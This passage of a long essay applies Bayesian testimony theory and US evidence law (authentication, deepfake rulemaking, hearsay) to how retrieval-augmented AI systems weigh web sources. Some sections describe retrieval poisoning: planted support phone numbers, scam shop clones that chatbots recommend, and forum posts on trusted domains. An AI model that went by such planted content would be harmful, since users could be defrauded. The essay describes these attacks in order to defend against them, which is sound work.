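Many news reports resemble the lottery. Any exact vote count in a village council election is improbable beforehand, but a careless reporter would be unlikely to invent that particular count. The report that Donald Trump had died of rabies was closer to the urn, because it was a single sensational alternative to the ordinary situation. A system that discounted every surprising claim equally would miss a lot of real news.

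Hume found some marvels more believable than others. He said that if authors in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, and travellers everywhere brought back the same tradition, philosophers should accept it. If physicians and the whole court reported that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and then returned to rule for three years, he would suspect a trick. If the story also served a new religion, he would reject it without further examination, because people in all ages had fallen for such stories.

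Hume is partly right under this model, since religious enthusiasm gives people a motive to tell miracle stories and so raises *a*. But refusing to examine the evidence goes too far. Earman imagines witnesses who think faith should not rest on miracles and who are determined to keep false ones out of the record. Their rate of false reports might be quite low, and Hume's general history of religious fraud would be the wrong sample for judging them.

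A hearer also should not set the probability of a strange event to zero. Earman thinks little of stories about alien abduction, but won't assign them zero probability, because no evidence could raise a probability of zero. Likewise, if training leads a model to treat a later event as impossible, no number of accurate reports will correct the model.

### Agreement among sources

An anonymous essay of 1699, which Earman also reprints, proposed a rule for combining witnesses that does not hold in general. Under this rule, each witness supplies a fraction of the certainty still missing. If that fraction is 5/6, one witness gives 5/6 of certainty, two give 35/36, and three give 215/216. Ten witnesses who each give only half of certainty would together give 1023/1024. But if the claim was as likely as not to begin with, a witness who leaves it at one half has a likelihood ratio of 1, and ten such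 witnesses still leave it at one half.

Under Bayes' rule, a hearer can combine reports from several sources by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided that the sources are conditionally independent. This means that among cases where the claim is true, one source's report does not make another's any more or less likely, and the same holds among cases where the claim is false. Accurate sources will still tend to agree overall, because they respond to the same facts.

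Independent reports multiply the odds of an event, so many weak reports can make a very unlikely event probable. Charles Babbage argued against Hume in 1838 that enough independent witnesses could establish any miracle, as long as each told the truth more often than not. Earman weakens this condition, showing that each witness only has to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. Suppose each would report it with probability 0.7 if it happened and 0.6 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.17, but 90 such independent reports would make a one-in-a-million event more likely than not.

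*Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, examines cases in which agreement among several independent witnesses justifies more confidence in a less plausible report than in a more plausible one. This can happen in a raffle where each witness has an 80% chance of being reliable and an unreliable witness names a ticket at random. If one witness names a ticket, the probability that it won is about 82% with ten tickets in the raffle and 80% with a thousand. If two witnesses name the same ticket, the probabilities are 99.5% and 99.99%, because two random guesses are less likely to match when there are more tickets. This reasoning doesn't apply to two pages written by the same liar, who can repeat any detail in both.

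### What a shared origin does to the figures

For the earlier example of sources with *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.1, three independent reports have a combined ratio of 41 × 41 × 41, or about 69,000. If there is a 10% chance that all three come from one origin, and so count as no more than a single report, calculating the combined ratio takes four steps.

1. With separate origins, all three reports appear with probability 0.82³ ≈ 0.551 if the claim is true and 0.02³ = 0.000008 if it is false.
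2. With one origin, they appear together with probability 0.82 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false.
3. Weighting these by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.551 + 0.1 × 0.82 ≈ 0.578 if the claim is true, and 0.9 × 0.000008 + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002007 if it is false.
4. The ratio is 0.578 / 0.002007, or about 290.

Nearly all of the 0.002007 comes from the shared origin, because three independent sources would almost never make the same false claim. For a claim with a starting probability of one in a thousand, the small suspicion of a shared origin cuts the final probability from 98.6% to about 22%. Two reports under the same suspicion would also have given about 290, so the third adds nothing.

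The loss is greater if the shared origin would be someone determined to spread this claim, because *a* is then 1 for that origin but still 0.1 for separate ones.

| Chance that all three reports share an origin | Ratio if the shared origin is an ordinary source | Ratio if it would certainly push the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| 1% | 2,700 | 280 |
| 10% | 290 | 30 |
| 50% | 69 | 8 |
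| 100% | 41 | 5 |

*Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, quotes Peter Millican's related complaint that Earman's treatment of miracles ignores how anyone could know that the witnesses are independent. The post gives the example of Paul's statement that five hundred people saw the risen Jesus. This is one report about five hundred witnesses, not five hundred reports. A web page that says thousands of patients recommend a clinic is likewise one report.

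Sources can also lack independence even if they never communicate. Arif Ahmed, in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015), argues that even honest witnesses who never collude lack the independence that Babbage's argument needs. His thought experiment, as Philosophical Disquisitions explains it, puts each witness in a sealed cell facing a stage. Each writes that a man walked across a tank of water. The witnesses could not have influenced each other, but a good illusion would have fooled them all. If it was an illusion, each report of the walk makes the next more likely, because it is evidence that the illusion was convincing.

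Suppose a miracle has a probability of one in a million and a perfect illusion one in a thousand, and either would produce the same reports. More witnesses would eventually rule out every other explanation, but they couldn't distinguish the miracle from the illusion, so the probability of the miracle would never rise above about one in a thousand. Witnesses beneath the tank would help more than another hundred in front of it, because they might rule out the illusion.

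Web pages can share an error even when none of them copied another. Ten reporters who have never met can all believe one doctored photograph, and authors who draft their articles with the same language model can repeat the same invented fact without reading each other's work. Checking for copying would not reveal either case.

Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, attacks the idea that agreement lends special support. He argues that if conditional independence were enough, a scientist could raise the support for a result to the maximum by repeating the experiment with trivial changes, which is absurd. But slightly altered experiments usually share sources of error, so they are not conditionally independent. Hudson himself suggests that common causes unrelated to the truth are part of the problem. His objection therefore counts against assuming independence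 too freely, but not against using the multiplication rule where independence holds.

### When more believers add nothing

Someone who can't judge a subject for themselves can be misled by counting how many people agree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as accurate as the guru, and so looks like a respectable source. But once a hearer knows the guru's opinion, learning that a follower shares it adds no evidence. The same is true of rumours that everyone passes on uncritically.

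Goldman's proof splits the likelihood ratio for two believers, X and Y, into two factors. The first is the ratio for X's belief alone. The second is the probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X if it is false. A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are 1, the second factor is 1, and Y's belief adds no evidence. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector.

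Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have investigated separately, for example by running another experiment. Or Y may have started from X's reasons, looked for objections X had not considered, and answered them. A newspaper that phones the hospital before repeating a rival's story adds some evidence, but a site that automatically copies the story adds none.

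Jennifer Lackey argues that dependent beliefs generally do add support when people form them responsibly. Barnett illustrates her view in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam in which Chad takes his answer from Beth, while Anna gives a different one. Chad's agreement makes Beth's answer slightly more likely to be right than Anna's if he checked it, or at least had grounds for thinking Beth good at logic, but not if he copied blindly. Lackey says that if Chad copied blindly, he isn't Beth's equal as a reasoner, so that case doesn't show that dependence itself makes an opinion worthless.

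Barnett replies with an example in which everyone reasons equally well. Dawn sexes chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people use the chickens' strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An outsider should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions have in effect supplied one result. Barnett concludes that an additional opinion should carry no weight if the hearer could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions they already knew.

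Lackey's point about checking is compatible with Goldman's condition, since a person who checks is more likely to repeat a truth than a falsehood. Builders can use Barnett's test to identify perfect copies, but they also need Goldman's condition. A site that republishes stories at random passes Barnett's test because its choices are unpredictable, even though its copies add no evidence.

Bovens and Hartmann found a more surprising exception, in which two reports from a single source can support a claim more strongly than one report from each of two independent sources. With one claim under test, this happens when (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than one half. In their example, *r* and *a* are both 0.2, and the claim under test is an imperfect sign of a hypothesis that starts at 50%. Two reports from one source raise the hypothesis to 80%, compared with 77% for reports from two separate sources.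 An unreliable source would seldom have made the report twice, so the repetition suggests that the source is reliable.

The result depends on an unreliable source choosing its answer afresh each time. That may be true of a faulty thermometer, but a liar will probably repeat a story. At *r* = 0.8 the condition can't hold, so two independent sources are always better. Another of their results is more useful on the web. Confidence in a hypothesis can fall when a doubtful source gives a second favourable report on a different point, because the source begins to look like one that says yes to everything, as a review site does if it praises every clinic.

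### What a system can estimate

A system can estimate *r* from a source's track record if someone has checked enough of its claims on the subject. Algorithms can also estimate the accuracy of many sources from how they agree with one another. An estimate of *r* assumes that the source will keep behaving as it has, which an adversary may not do. Estimating *a* is harder. A system can consider who would gain from the claim and assume *a* is close to 1 for advertising, but it has to guess the motives of an author it can't identify.

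Two pages with overlapping text probably share an origin. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of this than shared facts, because accurate authors will agree on the facts anyway but are unlikely to misspell a surname the same way independently. Shared ownership, links and citations can reveal other connections. The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that two pages are independent, since a language model can reword an article in seconds and an owner can register sites under different names.

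Even a model that knew how all its sources were linked would still have to work out how to correct for those links. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, point out that sources can agree because they used the same evidence, talked to each other, or had similar training. These causes can produce the same pattern of agreement but require different corrections. The usual tool for such corrections is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, but it does not allow influence to run in a circle. Pilditch and colleagues argue that it therefore fails on even a small social network, where people influence those who influence them. The web has such a loop whenever a blog reports a chatbot's answer and the chatbot later retrieves the blog.

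The chance of a hidden common origin remains largely an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it, more than to the reliability scores. Three reports with *r* = 0.8 and a 10% chance of a shared origin give a ratio of 290. Raising *r* to 0.9 increases the ratio to about 770, while reducing the chance of a shared origin to 1% instead increases it to about 2,700.

When several pages on the open web make the same claim, it seems safest to assume a substantial chance that they share an origin, unless the system can identify separate routes to the claim. A regulator's inspection and a hospital's own patient register are separate routes, because either could have shown the claim to be false when the other did not. Five articles that give the same figure without naming a source should count as little more than one.

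## Authentication, or checking who is speaking

The clinic's admission of a high infection rate had a likelihood ratio of 401 only if the clinic wrote it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the site is run by an impostor who would certainly publish the admission, whether or not it was true. The admission then appears with probability 0.95 × 0.802 + 0.05 ≈ 0.812 if the infection rate is high and 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 ≈ 0.052 if it is not, so the ratio falls to about 16. Even a 1% chance of such an impostor lowers it to about 67.

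Lawyers call this kind of checking authentication, which means showing that an item is what someone says it is, though an authentic letter can still contain lies. The US federal courts' rules on authentication are useful here because they state how much evidence is enough and who has to produce it.

### The low standard in Rule 901

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. If the item is also admissible under the other rules, the jury sees it, and the opposing party can still argue that it is a forgery.

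Rule 901(b) gives examples of evidence that is enough to authenticate an item. A witness who was there can say that a photograph shows the scene, and someone who knows a person's voice or handwriting can identify it. A letter can qualify if it mentions facts that few people except its supposed author knew. A document can qualify if it is at least twenty years old, does not look suspicious and turned up where a genuine one would probably be. The party offering machine records can describe the process that produced them and show that it gives accurate results.

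Judges apply a stricter standard to most other preliminary questions, such as whether a witness is qualified to testify as an expert. Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides these questions personally, and the proponent must show that the necessary facts are more likely true than not (a preponderance of the evidence). The Supreme Court supplied that standard in 1987, but it is still not in the rule's text. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) proposes adding it. Jesse Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules.

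Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a letter is genuine. The judge would exclude it under the preponderance standard, but would admit it under Rule 901 as long as a reasonable juror could put the chance above 50%.

Courts can accept such a low standard because the opposing party is present and has every reason to expose a forgery, and because forgers risk prison. A retrieval-augmented system has no opposing party, and the same model often both admits a page and weighs it. The system could still admit pages on thin evidence of authorship, but it would have to include the remaining doubt when weighing them, as in the clinic calculation, rather than treat a page that is probably the clinic's as certainly the clinic's.

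### Self-authenticating items

Rule 902 lists items that need no outside evidence of authenticity, including sealed and signed public documents, certified copies of public records, official publications, newspapers, and the labels companies put on their goods. The idea is that people seldom forge such things, or that forging them is difficult and dangerous. When the rules were new, the drafters called the likelihood of anyone forging a newspaper "slight indeed". Furman's committee now says newspapers and other publications are the self-authenticating items most obviously at risk from AI fabrication.

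A list of trusted issuers can also leave out genuine ones. Rule 902(1) covers the public records of many governments but does not mention federally recognised Indian tribes. Prosecutors who needed to prove that a defendant or victim was Indian therefore had to authenticate tribal records in another way, and in some recent cases they failed. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2026 to seek public comment on adding the tribes. A list of trusted domains will have similar gaps, and the organisations it omits will tend to be those its compilers rarely deal with.

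Since 2017, Rule 902 has also let a qualified person certify electronic evidence in writing, which saves calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generated, such as a computer's log of the devices plugged into it. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, and the certificate usually relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. If anyone changes a single letter in the file, the program will produce a different string, so matching hashes show that a copy is exact, but not that the original's contents are true. Furman quotes the drafters' warning that a certificate under Rule 902(13) leaves the other side free to object that the information is unreliable.

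### The draft rule on AI fabrications

The committee has been working on a special rule for deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI. According to *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, a version the committee considered in November 2024 covered "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence". The working draft of Rule 901(c) in Furman's report covers only fabrication by generative AI, but it applies to any kind of item, including self-authenticating ones.

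Suppose an employee offers a recording of her manager threatening her, and the manager's lawyer says it is a deepfake. Under the draft, the lawyer's claim has no effect unless he presents enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated at least part of the recording. If he does, the employee must persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a colleague who recognises the manager's voice would normally satisfy Rule 901, but according to the draft's explanatory note, it will not ordinarily meet the higher standard, since a good fake would fool the colleague too.

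Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, lists eight kinds of evidence of fabrication that the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed naming in the note. They include inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the item, and independent evidence that contradicts the item. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the item, while the rest concern its history and surroundings.

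In May 2026 the committee decided to hold the draft back, mainly because courts had seen few deepfakes. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had surveyed federal judges in January. Of the 931 who responded, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of them had seen this only once. The committee also wanted technical advice on whether the rule should cover all AI and whether it was necessary. Because rule-making is slow, the committee planned to keep a finished text ready in case the problem grew.

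The survey could count only the fakes that someone had noticed. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get a person indicted. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication became public when a judge sentenced the informant in open court for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The committee heard of the case only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

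The committee returned to the subject in Boston on October 15, 2026, and first heard from a panel of experts. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media. The meeting seems to have settled nothing, since Brinsa wrote five days later that Rule 901(c) was a working draft that the committee had not approved. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project, which also includes draft Rule 707 on the reliability of acknowledged AI output.

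### Whether people can recognise a fake

Judges and juries can apply these rules well only if they can tell genuine items from fakes, or at least know when they can't. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports that Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested this on 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students. Each participant classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated.

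Overall, participants did slightly worse than guessing, scoring at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text. They too often accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video and text as fabricated. Legal training did not improve their accuracy, and they were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately.

People who score below chance must be relying on signs that point the wrong way, such as taking tidy prose for a machine's work. Another set of 28 items might have given a somewhat different score, but the lawyers did no better than anyone else, which is a problem for a system that depends on their judgement. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make the opponent's first step easier than the draft rule does. Once the opponent gave a specific reason to suspect AI, the proponent would have to prove authenticity by a preponderance of the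 evidence, and courts would routinely examine the item's origin and custody, with help from experts and technical screening.

The result for text matters most to builders of retrieval systems. The study did not test language models, which may do better or worse. But developers often train models on human ratings, and if those ratings cover which pages look authentic, the model would learn from judgements less accurate than chance.

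### Unfounded claims of fakery

If people know that convincing fakes exist, a liar can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian litigators expect more deepfakes and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, by the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), summarises the Council's guidance for judges on claims that evidence is fake. Under the guidance, a judge should neither accept such a claim merely because deepfake technology exists nor dismiss it without considering it. The challenger needs evidence, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or someone's motive to fabricate. The guidance cites an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the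 court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

American courts can already exclude a general attack on digital evidence. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), which Furman's report cites, an appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence show how easily anyone can fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

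A retrieval system needs the same protection. Suppose a drug regulator publishes a safety warning and the manufacturer's supporters post that the warning is an AI-generated hoax. They would post this whether or not the warning was genuine, so the accusation has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the model's confidence in the warning. If a bare accusation were enough to make a model drop a page, suppressing true reports would be even easier than planting false ones. The system should consider more specific objections that it can check, such as a claim that the warning is missing from the regulator's website.

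The Council also tells judges to treat authentication, reliability and weight as separate questions, and to ask who is vouching for an item. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" can show that the file exists, but can't vouch for what is in it. Much of the web is material reposted by people who, like that witness, never knew where it came from.

### What technical records prove

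In court, the opposing party looks for signs of fabrication. A retrieval system would have to check for them itself, which it can do only if its builders give it more than the text of the page.

A system can most easily get evidence about domain names. When a program connects to a website over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, the site presents a certificate showing that it controls the domain in the address. Nearly all the sites people visit now have one. The certificate proves that the page came from whoever controls that domain, which is useful if the system already knows that the domain belongs to, say, the World Health Organization. To publish a fake page there, an attacker would have to break into the site, hijack the domain's registration, or buy the domain after its owner had let it lapse. But an impostor can register a similar name and get a free certificate for it within minutes.

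Some certificates also name a company, after the issuer checks that the company legally exists. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that this name can still mislead. He registered a business called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got a certificate in that name, for less than $200 in total. The well-known payments company Stripe, Inc is registered in Delaware. Nobody had lied, because companies in different states can have the same name.

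HTTPS protects the connection, not the page. If a search company copies the page into its index and later passes some of the text to a model, the only evidence of where the text came from is the search company's claim. A digital signature solves this problem because it can travel with the content. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

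The main such system for media is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains it. A C2PA record is a signed account of how a file was made and edited. Some Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phone can create these records, and OpenAI attaches them to images its models generate. Most images online still have no such record, and ordinary web text hardly ever has one.

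An attacker can usually remove a C2PA record by taking a screenshot. Since most genuine pictures lack a record too, a missing one proves very little. Forging a record is harder but possible. In 2025 a photographer found that the multiple-exposure function of Nikon's Z6 III could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. Even a camera without such a flaw will sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen. The Canadian guidance makes the same point about logs and metadata, which can show that nobody changed a file after it was saved but not that the original content was real.

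A company can watermark text by slightly biasing its model's choice of words so that a detector can later recognise the text. According to Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, Anthropic published details of such a system in August 2026, and Google appears to have been doing something similar. A watermark can show that a particular company's model wrote a passage, but it does not identify the person or business that published it, and an honest clinic may well have used a model to draft its opening hours. Anderson told the October panel that each company runs its own watermarking system, so no universal check exists.

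The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which passed a trillion saved pages in 2025, can show what a page at a given address said on a given day. This exposes a site that has quietly rewritten an old prediction, or a shop that claims to have traded for thirty years on a domain that was empty last spring. Coverage is uneven, partly because some sites block the archive, as Reddit did for most of its pages in 2025. A patient attacker can also publish a falsehood early and let the archive record it. Tampering with the archive takes more skill, but Ada Lerner, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner showed in 2017 that outsiders could change how some archived pages appeared by supplying pieces the archive had failed to save.

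An edit history shows which account added which words. Wikipedia keeps one for every article, and public software projects keep them for their code, but few other websites publish one. With a history, a system can detect that a surprising sentence is three hours old and that the account that added it has never edited anything else. An attacker can get around this by opening accounts in advance, making harmless edits for some months, and then inserting the sentence. This takes time, which deters someone who wants to plant falsehoods in thousands of articles more than someone who needs a single sentence.

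### Fake shops

Shopping is a fair test of these checks because a shopper sent to an impostor's site can lose money even if the rest of the answer is right. The company Podqi asked chatbots questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy their products and what their regional websites were. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some of the sites impersonated real retailers, some used the names of defunct ones, and others sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and only 9% warned against it.

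The rules committee waited mainly because deepfakes seldom came up in court. Given these figures, a builder of shopping assistants can't give the same reason for waiting to act on fake shops.

A valid certificate does little to distinguish fake online shops from real ones. Suppose a shopper asks for a boot maker's Canadian site, and the search returns one that has a 50% chance of being genuine. If 99% of genuine regional sites and 95% of fake ones have valid certificates, finding a certificate raises that chance to only 51%.

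A link from the boot maker's main site is much better evidence. Suppose the main site links to 60% of the maker's genuine regional sites and, through a mistake or a break-in, to one fake in a thousand. The likelihood ratio of a link is then 600, and the probability that the Canadian site is genuine rises to 99.8%. Without a link, the probability falls to about 29%, which justifies caution but does not prove fraud. The link must come from the boot maker's site, where a fake shop can't easily add one, since any shop can link to the boot maker.

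This method requires knowing the main site's true address. For a famous brand, the model may have learned the address in training, or can find it in the company's official filings. A small brand's address may have no such reliable source, which could be one reason scam sites displaced small brands most often in Podqi's tests. Questions about regional websites also produced more risky answers than some other kinds. Unfamiliar addresses are normal for regional sites, so a fake one doesn't stand out.

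Impostors are even harder to detect when the real retailer has closed. Landymore also mentions a finding by Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, that ChatGPT recommended clones of defunct brands' websites built to steal bank details. No company is left to link to the right site or disown the wrong one. If the impostor has bought the brand's old domain, the address will match what the model learned in training, and archived copies of the site will show years of honest trading. The system would have to look beyond the page to find out that the company had closed.

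### Planted phone numbers and unknown commenters

Fraudsters also plant false customer-support numbers where chatbots will find them, a scheme reported under the name "Dark Sourcery". Under Rule 901, a party can authenticate a call to a business by showing that the caller dialled the number assigned to that business at the time, and that the conversation concerned business normally done by phone. A fraudster who poses as an airline's support desk and asks for a booking reference can meet the second requirement. Only the first protects the caller, because it depends on a record the fraudster does not control.

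A retrieval system can apply the same rule by taking an organisation's contact details only from a domain it has already tied to that organisation. This is easy to compute, and the system ignores numbers on any other site, however respectable. For example, a university's website is authentic evidence of the university's phone number, but if someone has uploaded a document there that gives an airline's number, the university's reputation is not evidence that the number is correct.

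The rule still has a gap because many companies run public support forums on their own domains. A stranger can post a phone number there, and every check on the domain will succeed. The certificate, the archived copy and the link from the main site verify only who runs the site, not who posted the number.

Courts have faced this problem with social media. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors offered a profile page from the Russian network VK that carried the defendant's name and photograph. The appeals court held that the trial judge should have excluded it because no evidence showed that the defendant had created the page. Two years later, in *United States v. Browne*, prosecutors relied on a certificate from Facebook to authenticate chat messages. Another appeals court held that Facebook could confirm that certain accounts had exchanged messages at certain times, but not who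 had written them. The messages were still admissible because witnesses and the defendant's statements tied him to the account.

A model should therefore treat a comment on a hospital's website as the word of an unidentified member of the public, and the hospital's record for accuracy should not raise the comment's *r*. An account name gives some evidence about the speaker if the account has a history or the host has checked the holder's identity, but anyone can type a name. Attackers who poison forum pages exploit systems that miss these distinctions.

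On a company's web page, a heading, a box and a username usually separate readers' comments from the article. A program that copies plain text into the model's input may drop all of these, so that a phone number posted by a stranger directly follows the company's own words. Builders can preserve the boundary by labelling each passage with both the site it came from and its author. If a site accepts public posts and the software can't tell who wrote a passage, it is safer to label the author "unknown".

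## Hearsay rules and speakers who cannot be questioned

Even when a system can identify a page's author, it can't ask them how they learned what they wrote, whether they meant it literally or what they stand to gain. Courts have the same difficulty when a witness repeats what somebody else said, and common-law courts handle it through the rule against hearsay.

### What counts as hearsay

Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker made other than while testifying at the current trial, and that a party offers as evidence that it is true. The speaker must be a person, and a statement is anything they intended as an assertion, including a written sentence or a pointed finger. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code (2021), written material includes electronically stored information, so a web page counts. Rule 802 bars hearsay unless a federal statute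 or a court rule allows it.

By this definition, nearly everything a retrieval-augmented system reads is hearsay, because the author is absent and the system usually treats the text as evidence that its claims are true.

Some uses of a page do not depend on whether it is true. The drafters' notes to the rules, printed in the U.S. Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), mention a case in which a car manufacturer could offer customers' letters of complaint to explain why it had cancelled a dealer's franchise, whether or not the complaints were justified. Similarly, if a user asks what rumours are going around about a bank, a page that repeats one is direct evidence that the rumour exists. Gemini used Germain's article this way once it began describing the hot-dog ranking as a test of AI search.

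Conduct that nobody meant as an assertion also falls outside the definition of hearsay. If a hospital advertises for five infection-control nurses, it may have an infection problem, although it isn't claiming to have one. The drafters thought people were less likely to fake such conduct than to lie in words. That is probably right as long as nobody knows that a system draws inferences from the conduct. A competitor who knows this could easily post a false job advertisement.

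### What cross-examination is for

The law professor Edmund Morgan analysed the dangers of hearsay in 1948, and Laurence Tribe arranged them as a triangle in *Triangulating Hearsay* (1974). Its corners are the speaker's words, the speaker's belief and the fact. A listener first infers the belief from the words, and can go wrong if the speaker was insincere or ambiguous. The listener then infers the fact from the belief, and can go wrong if the speaker misperceived the event or later misremembered it. Fricker's distinction between sincerity and competence divides the problem in nearly the same way.

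Suppose a guest writes in March that a hotel's pool was closed all January. The guest may have tried a locked side door and missed the main one, or may be thinking of a different hotel. The guest may also own a competing hotel across the road, or may mean only that the pool closed early each evening. A lawyer could quickly settle most of these doubts by questioning the guest.

Courts want witnesses to testify under oath, before the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination. The drafters emphasized cross-examination most, though they called its effectiveness a "belief, or perhaps hope". An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2026 follows the same reasoning. Previously, a party could usually offer a witness's earlier contradictory statement as proof of the facts only if the witness had made it under oath in a formal proceeding. The text that Chief Justice John Roberts (2026) sent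 to Congress drops that condition for any witness who can be cross-examined about the statement. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) had argued that the dangers of hearsay largely disappear when the speaker is in court to answer questions.

Ambiguity is a bigger problem with retrieval than for an ordinary reader, because the software often passes on only a few paragraphs of a page. An article debunking a cancer cure may describe the cure for three paragraphs before explaining that it doesn't work. If the system copies only those paragraphs, an honest and competent author will appear to testify to the opposite of what they believe. Builders can reduce this danger without judging anyone's character by having the model open the whole page before relying on a passage from it.

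### Exceptions and their reasons

The drafters thought that much evidence given without an oath or cross-examination was better than much that witnesses give in court, so they kept the common law's list of exceptions to the hearsay rule. Each exception covers a type of statement whose circumstances supposedly make up for the missing cross-examination. The reasons behind the exceptions are more useful to a builder than the legal categories, because the builder can check each reason against what a system can observe and what an adversary can fake.

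A present sense impression is a statement a speaker makes describing an event while it is happening or immediately afterwards. The speaker has had no time to forget and supposedly no time to invent a lie. If someone stuck in front of a bridge posts that it is closed, the post would qualify.

Business records qualify for the hearsay exception in Rule 803(6) if someone with knowledge supplied the information at about the time of the event and the organisation made such records regularly in the course of its activities. These records are considered reliable because routine makes people careful, employees have a duty to get the entries right, and the business loses money if its stock list is wrong. A judge can still exclude a record if the opponent shows that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

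Rule 803(8) makes an exception for public records because officials have a duty to report accurately and because a clerk who registered thousands of births won't remember a particular one. The exception is narrower where the state has its own interest. Prosecutors generally can't use it to give the jury a police officer's written observations instead of having the officer testify. A system could copy this limit by trusting a health ministry's count of registered pharmacies more than its account of how it responded to an epidemic.

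Market quotations, directories and similar compilations are admissible if the public or a profession generally relies on them. A publisher of commodity prices would lose subscribers if its prices were wrong. Many "best of" lists on the web imitate such compilations, but their publishers earn their money from the companies they rank, so they lose no income when a mistake favours a paying company.

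Under the exception for learned treatises, a lawyer can read from a medical textbook if an expert witness or the judge accepts it as a reliable authority. Specialists write such books for other specialists, who would notice errors. The lawyer can read from the book only in connection with an expert's testimony, and jurors can't take it with them when they deliberate, because lay readers might misapply it. A model can also misapply a textbook, for instance by recommending the adult dose for a child.

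A statement against interest is one that a reasonable person would make only if they believed it, because it could cost them money or expose them to a lawsuit or prosecution. The hearsay exception for such statements applies only if the speaker is unavailable. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine had confessed and also named the person he said it belonged to. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, since mixing in some damaging truth is a good way to make a lie convincing. A clinic might admit that its waiting room is shabby and then claim the best surgical results in the country. The admission should raise the model's confidence that the waiting room is shabby, but barely change its confidence in the claim about surgery.

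Rule 807 provides a residual exception for statements that fit none of these categories. The judge must find that the statement has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, considering all the circumstances and any corroborating evidence. The statement must also be better evidence on the point than anything else the party could get with reasonable effort. That last condition suits a system that can run another search. If a blog summarises an inspection report that is available online, the system should fetch the report.

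### *Palmer v. Hoffman* and pages written for machines

On the night of December 25, 1940, a train was involved in a fatal accident at a level crossing in Massachusetts. Two days later the engineer gave a statement to a railroad official and a representative of the state's utilities commission. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered the signed statement as a business record. This was plausible because railroads routinely investigate accidents, but in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) the Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude the statement. Payrolls and bills help to run a railroad, but the Court wrote that the "primary utility" of accident reports like this one "is in litigating, not in railroading".

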